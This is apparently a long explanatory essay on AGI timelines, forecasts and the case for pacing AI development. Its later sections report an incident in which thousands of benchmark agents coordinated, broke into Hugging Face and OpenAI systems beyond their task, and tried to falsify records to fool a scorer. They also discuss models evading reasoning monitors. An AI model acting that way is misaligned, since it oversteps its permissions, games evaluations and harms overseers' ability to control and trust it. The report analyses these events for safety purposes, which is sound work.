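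The ten domains look the hardest for Astra to pass of the untested standards. A tester who followed Hendrycks and colleagues would probably dismiss Brockman's scratchpad as a workaround and give Astra a low score for memory storage, which would rule out an overall score of 100%.

### Facts and words

Further testing would fill in the three untested standards in the middle of the table, but it couldn't settle the argument. If Astra passed all three, it would still fail the charter's standard and Amodei's, and if it failed all three, it would still be an Emerging AGI. Brockman and Walsh could agree on every verdict and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

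If a tester found a simple puzzle that an eight-year-old solves and Astra doesn't, it might not change any minds. Walsh would take it as evidence that Astra isn't AGI, and Brockman could reply that he had always expected AGI to be jagged. They disagree about how many gaps a general intelligence may have, which depends on how the term is defined. So most of the dispute over whether Astra is AGI is about the definition. The factual disagreements are narrower, such as whether notes can stand in for learning and how often Astra fails when nobody checks its work.

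A vague term can be useful for years before its vagueness causes trouble. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares AGI to the destination of a drive to a region with vague borders. A family driving from London to the Scottish Highlands knows which way to go and roughly how far it is. Once they are among the hills, they may disagree about whether they have arrived, and no map will settle it because maps draw the border in different places. Similarly, "AGI" was a clear enough direction for a research field in 2002, when the best AI systems played chess and little else. Brockman's guess that the border lies at the last model, this one or the next reflects the uncertainty one would expect near a vague border.

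## When do forecasters expect AGI, and why do they disagree?

People in AI call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a "timeline" (IEEE Spectrum, *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*). As of late 2026, timelines range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently, but most of the disagreement would remain if they all used the same definition.

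The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. AI Impacts, a research group, put similar questions to AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group, published their own estimates in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and revised them slightly in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

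Two of the most quoted forecasters co-founded DeepMind. Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that he expects AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg said in September that he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026).

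| Respondents | What has to exist | Condition | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes four tests | None | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) |
| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI: the mental tasks most people can do | None stated | 50% by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An "automated coder" | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 |
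| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | "General" AI, which passes four harder tests | None | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |
| Superforecasters on FRI's panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth professionals in every desk job | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers asked by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply, unaided | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
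| Experts on FRI's panel, spring 2026 | As for the superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

### What would settle each question

FRI's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and more than half the panel must agree that such a system exists. The standard is demanding because it covers every such occupation. An AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers but only the average psychotherapist would not qualify.

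The harder Metaculus question has four parts, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. One system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot body;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions;
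- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts can settle the question. The robot test makes this standard harder to meet than FRI's definition in one respect, but the other requirements are much easier than matching the best tenth of every profession.

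Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out the four original tests for the weaker question: an easier Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam) and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more, so a system that could do all four tasks might still be disqualified. The forecast therefore partly depends on when somebody chooses to build and test a system under these rules. The middle half of the forecasts started at 23 September 2026, which had already passed by late October.

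Metaculus users also expect the first superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before their date for general AI. This comparison is rough, because different groups of users answered the questions and medians can't simply be added. But superintelligence could come first, because a machine could surpass everyone at mental work while robots still had trouble handling small plastic parts.

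### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2050 are 22 years apart, and different definitions of AGI probably explain at most six of those years. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expects full AGI, which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. That puts full AGI in about 2031 to 2034. FRI's standard probably lies between minimal and full AGI, since a 90th-percentile physicist doesn't have to produce theories on the level of Einstein's. Legg would therefore probably expect AI to meet FRI's standard by 2034, at least 16 years before the median expert does.

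*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) reports that people who had made predictions about AI in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than FRI's date, even though the standard is at least as demanding.

This split is only approximate, because someone who expects slower progress will also expect a longer wait between one standard and the next. If the median expert thinks AI will improve at a third of the rate Legg expects, Legg's wait of three to six years becomes nine to eighteen.

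FRI's 2050 date is also earlier than the year by which the panel's forecasts imply an even chance of AGI. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, which puts the date at about 2057.

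Wording can matter even more than the standard. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave even odds that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their even-odds date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Respondents may have pictured reluctant employers and slow regulators when asked about occupations, although AI Impacts defined both milestones by what machines could do. A survey date that changes this much with the wording can't be precise to within a decade.

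### Extending the time-horizon trend

Trend extrapolation relies less on opinion. Forecasters take something measurable and assume it keeps growing at its recent rate.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times to reach a month.

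| Doubling time | Calculation | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.8 × 4 ≈ 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 3.8 × 7 ≈ 27 months | Spring 2028 |

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can reportedly finish tasks about a working week long. This fits the faster rate, which reaches 40 hours in September 2026, rather than the slower rate, which reaches 40 hours in February 2027.

METR's uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters as much as the choice of growth rate. Its interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in October 2027 starting from 5 hours, but would have reached it in July 2026 starting from 66.

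The calculation rests on several assumptions that may not hold. The doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up its own development, or lengthen if chips run short. Month-long projects may also differ in kind from the tasks METR has measured, requiring more changes of plan and more negotiation with other people. Even a one-month horizon would not be enough for AGI, since a system could complete half of all month-long software projects and still fail at ordinary tasks that Legg would require.

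FRI's experts evidently don't extend the trend this way. When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the same expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only every two and a half years after that. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Much of the disagreement about AGI therefore already shows up in forecasts for the next four years, so it should shrink as the results come in.

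### Models of research automation

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on time horizons, but Lifland and colleagues now see "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would mean that AI can replace programmers. The group now also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. It gives coding uplift the most weight.

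Their first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference). Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

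Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on measurements that barely exist.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4, Anthropic employees' own estimate | 5 months | September 2027 |

METR thought its figure was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues think the Anthropic figure is probably too high.

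Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the inputs for all three, and he and his colleagues acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead trusted the model less, and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for factors it leaves out.

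The automated coder is only a step towards AGI. The full model also simulates the feedback loop that follows, in which automated coding and research speed up further AI progress. In August the group lowered the simulated rate of progress at this stage, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better methods. All of the group's forecasts assume that only technical limits hold developers back, so a government cap or a voluntary pause would delay the actual date even if the model were right.

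### The case for a later date

The philosopher Toby Ord expects limits on computing power to slow progress. In the AI Futures model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so steady gains require spending to keep multiplying. If a company's largest training run cost $1 billion and it tripled the computing power every year, the run four years later would cost $81 billion if the price of computing power stayed the same. Better software can make up for slower growth in computing power, but the forecast then depends on how quickly human or automated researchers find improvements.

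Yann LeCun's objection is more fundamental. He thinks large language models are a dead end, according to Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Hassabis disagrees and is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, but he thought fixing the shortcomings he sees in today's models would probably take one or two more breakthroughs. If he is right, extrapolating from past progress is of little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because it can't show when someone will have a new idea. Marcus goes further and rules out AGI this decade in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

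Requiring more reliability also makes the date later. For an employer who wants success four times out of five, the relevant measure is the 80% horizon, which was 3.1 hours in May 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is 5.75 doublings longer, so the horizon would reach it in April 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in September 2029 if each takes seven. On the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents, even the 50% horizon was only about 2 hours 15 minutes in October and was doubling roughly every five months, by the rough fit described earlier. At that pace it would reach a working month in May 2029, two years later than the most optimistic calculation from METR's data.

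### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on hard tests. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. According to FRI (2025), the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

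Later forecasts erred in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI-assisted proofs were claimed in 2026 for two of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. FRI's experts also expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure already close to that, 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, on 8 May, before the survey closed.

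People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Lifland found that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasts of AGI itself have often been too early. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that in March 2023 Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in a little over two years. At another point, The Decoder reported, they expected it in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date they had given in early 2020. Both dates passed with the question still open. The median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027 in autumn 2025, June 2028 by June 2026, and September 2027 by that October. Over the same year, the median for general AI moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Metaculus scores users for accuracy,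 but on a question that may stay open for years, they get their scores too late to learn much from them.

Surveys of experts have moved much less. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The definitions and respondents have changed since then, but the AI Impacts and FRI medians still fall within that decade. Given the test results of the past few years, this stability seems more likely to reflect slow updating than foresight.

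In 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a more testable forecast, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, they would expect an automated coder in mid-2027. They thought the scenario was accurate about the spread of automated coding in early 2026. It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one in mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against sophisticated criminals and insiders. Its largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI.

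The forecasters graded themselves, and the 70–90% figure depends on which measures they included. Lifland's record is a reason to be cautious about such models. His earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder, but his instinct was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### Forecasts from the people building AI

Hassabis moved his forecast for AGI earlier during 2026. In January he expected it in five to ten years. In the spring, according to Marcus, he said "2030 plus or minus a year", and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. His definition may have shifted too. In January he wanted a system with "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit, from new physics to new genres of art, as well as physical skills such as playing sport. Accounts of his October interview mention human-level cognition but not sport.

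Hassabis has a stake in how people respond to these dates. He left the daily management of Google DeepMind in August and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can attract investors and engineers and push governments to act. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using urgent language partly so that governments, economists and the public would take AGI more seriously.

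Legg's forecast is harder to attribute to changing commercial needs, since he already expected AGI around 2028 in his earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. His date could still be wrong, and he works for a company that benefits if people believe it. Developers see unreleased models, which gives them evidence that outside forecasters lack, but they can't determine from it how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

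Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from AI companies' leaders. The panel has often underestimated AI, so the gap doesn't prove that the leaders are exaggerating. It will soon be possible to check one of the leaders' predictions. According to The Free Press Journal, Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything within two or three years, which means by January 2028 at the latest.

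## Why do developers say progress should be slower?

Amodei expects AI to surpass nearly everyone within a few years, and since September 2026 he has argued that developers should take longer to get there. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies would continue training and improving models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much.

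### From the pause letter to pacing

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, quoted this passage in an open letter and said that point had come. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies did not agree.

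Amodei argues that nobody could have made good use of a pause in 2023, because the models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he makes a similar argument about legislation. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might well have missed the important ones. By June 2026, he thought that "the risks are clearly here".

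The comparison with bacteria goes too far. Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, was already known. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Researchers could also have used extra time in 2023 to prepare legislation, since Amodei says Congress can take several years to act. But they could not have studied hundreds of agents working together on an unauthorised project, because no such agents existed.

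The companies' public language changed within a few months. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as quoted in a blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). On 6 September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers had a shared set of safety standards. Altman endorsed Amodei's call the same month.

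### Could self-improvement outrun understanding?

Amodei's September essay and an earlier letter by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), make much the same argument:

1. AI systems may soon do most of the research that produces new AI systems, so capabilities could advance much faster.
2. The work of understanding and controlling those systems would not speed up as much.
3. Capabilities could therefore get beyond human control unless people can deliberately limit the pace.

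On the first premise, Amodei says self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, though according to the letter, nobody can easily predict how large the effect will be.

There is less direct evidence for the second premise. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports one reason to believe it, which comes from Pachocki. Developers grow large models through repeated optimisation instead of designing them part by part. Like neuroscientists studying the brain, they can explain particular mechanisms but not the whole. A better training method can therefore produce a more capable model that nobody understands any better than the last. Capability research also has clearer scores. A computer can measure whether a change reduced a model's loss, but not how the model will behave in a situation nobody has thought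 of.

Even a large speedup in safety research might not be enough to keep up with development. Suppose a company takes eight months to develop each model and six months to study it properly. AI then makes development four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. A new model arrives every two months but takes three months to study, so the researchers fall another month behind with each model.

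The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably helped it attract so many signatures, since someone who doubts that a slowdown will be necessary can still want one to be possible. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July and later 1,386, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed with a warning that pacing works only if countries do it together and could make things worse if done badly.

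### What happened at Hugging Face

Amodei's other concern is an incident that began in early July, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. On 8 July an agent stuck on its task found that it could leave messages in the agents' shared storage system and asked for help, and others replied. Within five days roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers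 and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security team didn't notice unusual activity until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

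Most of the trouble started with tasks the agents couldn't do. OpenAI says none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without exploiting the intended flaws. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check, so the agents could have submitted the codes days earlier and received full marks.

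### What the agents were trying to do

The transcripts contain little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said in a Fortune article (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, but their written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

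In transcripts published a month after the same Fortune article, agents often wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task. This contradicts the article's suggestion that the AI didn't know it was hacking, so ignorance doesn't explain the attack either. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase joined in anyway. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Some refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

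These findings rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not accurately describe what produced their actions. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope of their work and could redact what they published. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and some of them sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. But OpenAI also reports that agents ignored each other's requests and got in each other's way, which fits his description less well.

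### Would the same behaviour be worse in a more capable system?

Amodei argues that current training methods produce agents that sometimes act like this, and that agents' capabilities are growing quickly. He worries that if developers don't correct the behaviour first, a group of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The scale and timing are his guesses, but his argument depends only on capabilities growing faster than developers are fixing the behaviour.

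OpenAI's investigation gives some support to this. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more frequent, and training then reinforced those attempts. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

A sceptic could use the same investigation to argue that OpenAI needed to apply the safeguards it already had, which it could do without slowing down. OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached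 Hugging Face.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If one agent in 100 would try to break into outside systems, the safeguards would reduce that to one in 10,000. A test with 50,000 agents would still include about five, and it took only one to start the message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

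The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the broader case for alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because firms had to reorganise around it. They expect familiar precautions, such as monitoring a system and limiting its access, to keep people in control. The incident partly supports their view, since such precautions would probably have stopped it and the damage was small. But technologies like electricity spread slowly because organisations decide when to adopt them, whereas the agents got into Hugging Face within days without anyone at the company deciding to let them in.

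Developers' past warnings are another reason for doubt. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* notes that some of the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint. That history justifies discounting forecasts like Amodei's about a botnet, but it doesn't cast doubt on the transcripts.

### Are models getting harder to monitor?

The monitors that OpenAI says can catch the agents read what a model writes as it reasons. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other researchers called this method valuable but "fragile" in a joint paper, Gizmodo reports. A year later, the model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning, compared with earlier models.

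OpenAI also argues for caution because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and developers need to be able to tell what a model is doing to catch dangerous behaviour. It says a developer should have to show that it can monitor its models before making them more capable, and it wants this to be the main requirement for passing the first of its proposed capability thresholds.

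The evidence from Astra is mixed. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors when instructed to. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks requiring less reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model can recognise a test and its reasoning is harder to read. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* reports Pachocki's warning that more advanced systems could learn to reason about the checks on them and manipulate what they reveal.

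Slower progress wouldn't necessarily keep models' reasoning readable. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times so the model can do more computation before it writes anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. A company that spent two extra years on such a model would still be unable to monitor it. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which would address the design directly.

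### Does society need more time to decide?

Amodei argues that the public must have a say in how people use AI, and that democratic institutions need time to deliberate. If AI changes faster than those institutions can respond, companies will in effect make decisions that shouldn't be theirs. Suppose a law takes three years to pass. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the models in use when it takes effect will handle tasks more than 300 times as long as those lawmakers had in mind when they drafted it.

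Extra time would help only if legislators used it, and Amodei's account gives some reason to doubt they would. He recalls that policymakers were hard to persuade while AI looked like just another consumer product. Many became more open to action after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to cybersecurity. Slower progress might therefore also delay the events that prompt legislators to act. But California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws by the time of Mythos Preview, so at least some legislators had acted on warnings alone.

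### Could people control a perfectly aligned AI?

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which makes an argument that would hold even if alignment research succeeded completely. OpenAI says there that something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. The reasoning, with its unstated steps filled in, runs roughly as follows:

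1. People control a system only if they understand it well enough to judge when to overrule it.
2. Nobody could understand a system vastly more intelligent than people that well, even if it faithfully pursued what they intended.
3. People should remain in control of their future.
4. There should therefore be limits on how much more intelligent than people AI becomes.

Even a perfectly aligned AI adviser could end up making a finance minister's decisions for her. If every budget it proposed turned out well but was harder to follow than the last, then after ten years she would have the same legal powers as before, including the power to refuse to sign, but no way of telling when she should refuse.

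The argument depends on how much people value making their own decisions when a machine could make better ones. Someone who cares only about results might not object, since airline passengers give up control to a pilot whose work they don't understand and are better off for it. But passengers choose where to go, and other pilots can check that the pilot is competent. People could check the minister's adviser only by using another AI system, which the minister would have to trust in the same way.

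Altman doesn't want the limit to be permanent. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he says it could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. In the short term he expects monitorability and alignment to hold progress back, but he thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

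### Would extra time make AI safer?

Most of these arguments assume that developers could make AI safer if they had more time. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is true only if safety work takes calendar time, if researchers can do it on the models they already have, and if companies do it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, treats it as obvious that "safety progress takes time" at each stage of development. That would matter less if AI systems could do the safety research too. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was a small trial of this. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. People could not have read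 that much in six days. But the agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them, since the same model had taken part in the incident. AI made the reading much faster, but people still needed time to check the conclusions, and they have to check more when they trust the AI less.

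There is better evidence that current models are worth studying. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model breaks into infrastructure, and found that changing the instructions and software greatly affected the results. It could not have learned this from a model too weak to attempt a break-in. Whether such lessons will apply to later models is less certain. A monitor tuned to one model's written reasoning may be of little use with a successor that writes down less of its reasoning, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

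Whether companies would use the time well is harder to judge from outside. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would spend it on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing, and "operational excellence". OpenAI lacked the last of these in July. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance. OpenAI had the warning and the monitoring technology weeks before the attack, so a slower schedule would have prevented it only if staff had used the time to connect the two.

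OpenAI says it paused some of its training after the incident and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates them with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks for similar work, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These changes are specific, but the companies themselves report them, and nobody has yet measured how much they reduce the risk.

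### What would a delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown would delay those cures, and people would die who could otherwise have been saved.

Whether slowing AI would save lives overall depends partly on how many people the worst outcome could kill. Suppose that a one-year delay postpones cures that would have saved 20 million lives. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kall eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). If the worst possible disaster would kill 80 million, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 25 points. People who disagree about whether to slow down may therefore agree about the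 benefits of AI and differ mainly about how bad the worst outcome could be.

Slower progress may also do less harm than the calculation assumes. Amodei notes in his June essay that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through US or European regulation, and that AI could overload the system with new candidates. If regulators are the bottleneck, each year of slower progress would delay cures by less than a year. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models.

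### Should development stop altogether?

Some critics think developers who favor pacing admit that the danger is real but do far too little about it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car rather than slow down. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is especially scathing about Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, the waits add up to 84 days.

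That is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. He has also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. That would be the most delay one could expect, because researchers could keep improving AI with older models during each wait.

Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's argument.

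In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He and Häggström agree that careless development could be disastrous, and much of their disagreement is about how likely careful development is to succeed. Amodei believes that developers understand enough to steer the technology safely if they slow down.

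Others would stop only part of the work. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Someone could sign it and still welcome today's models. OpenAI comes close to this position when it says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI would let a developer proceed past each threshold after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, whereas the statement would also require public support.

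## What would slower or step-by-step development consist of?

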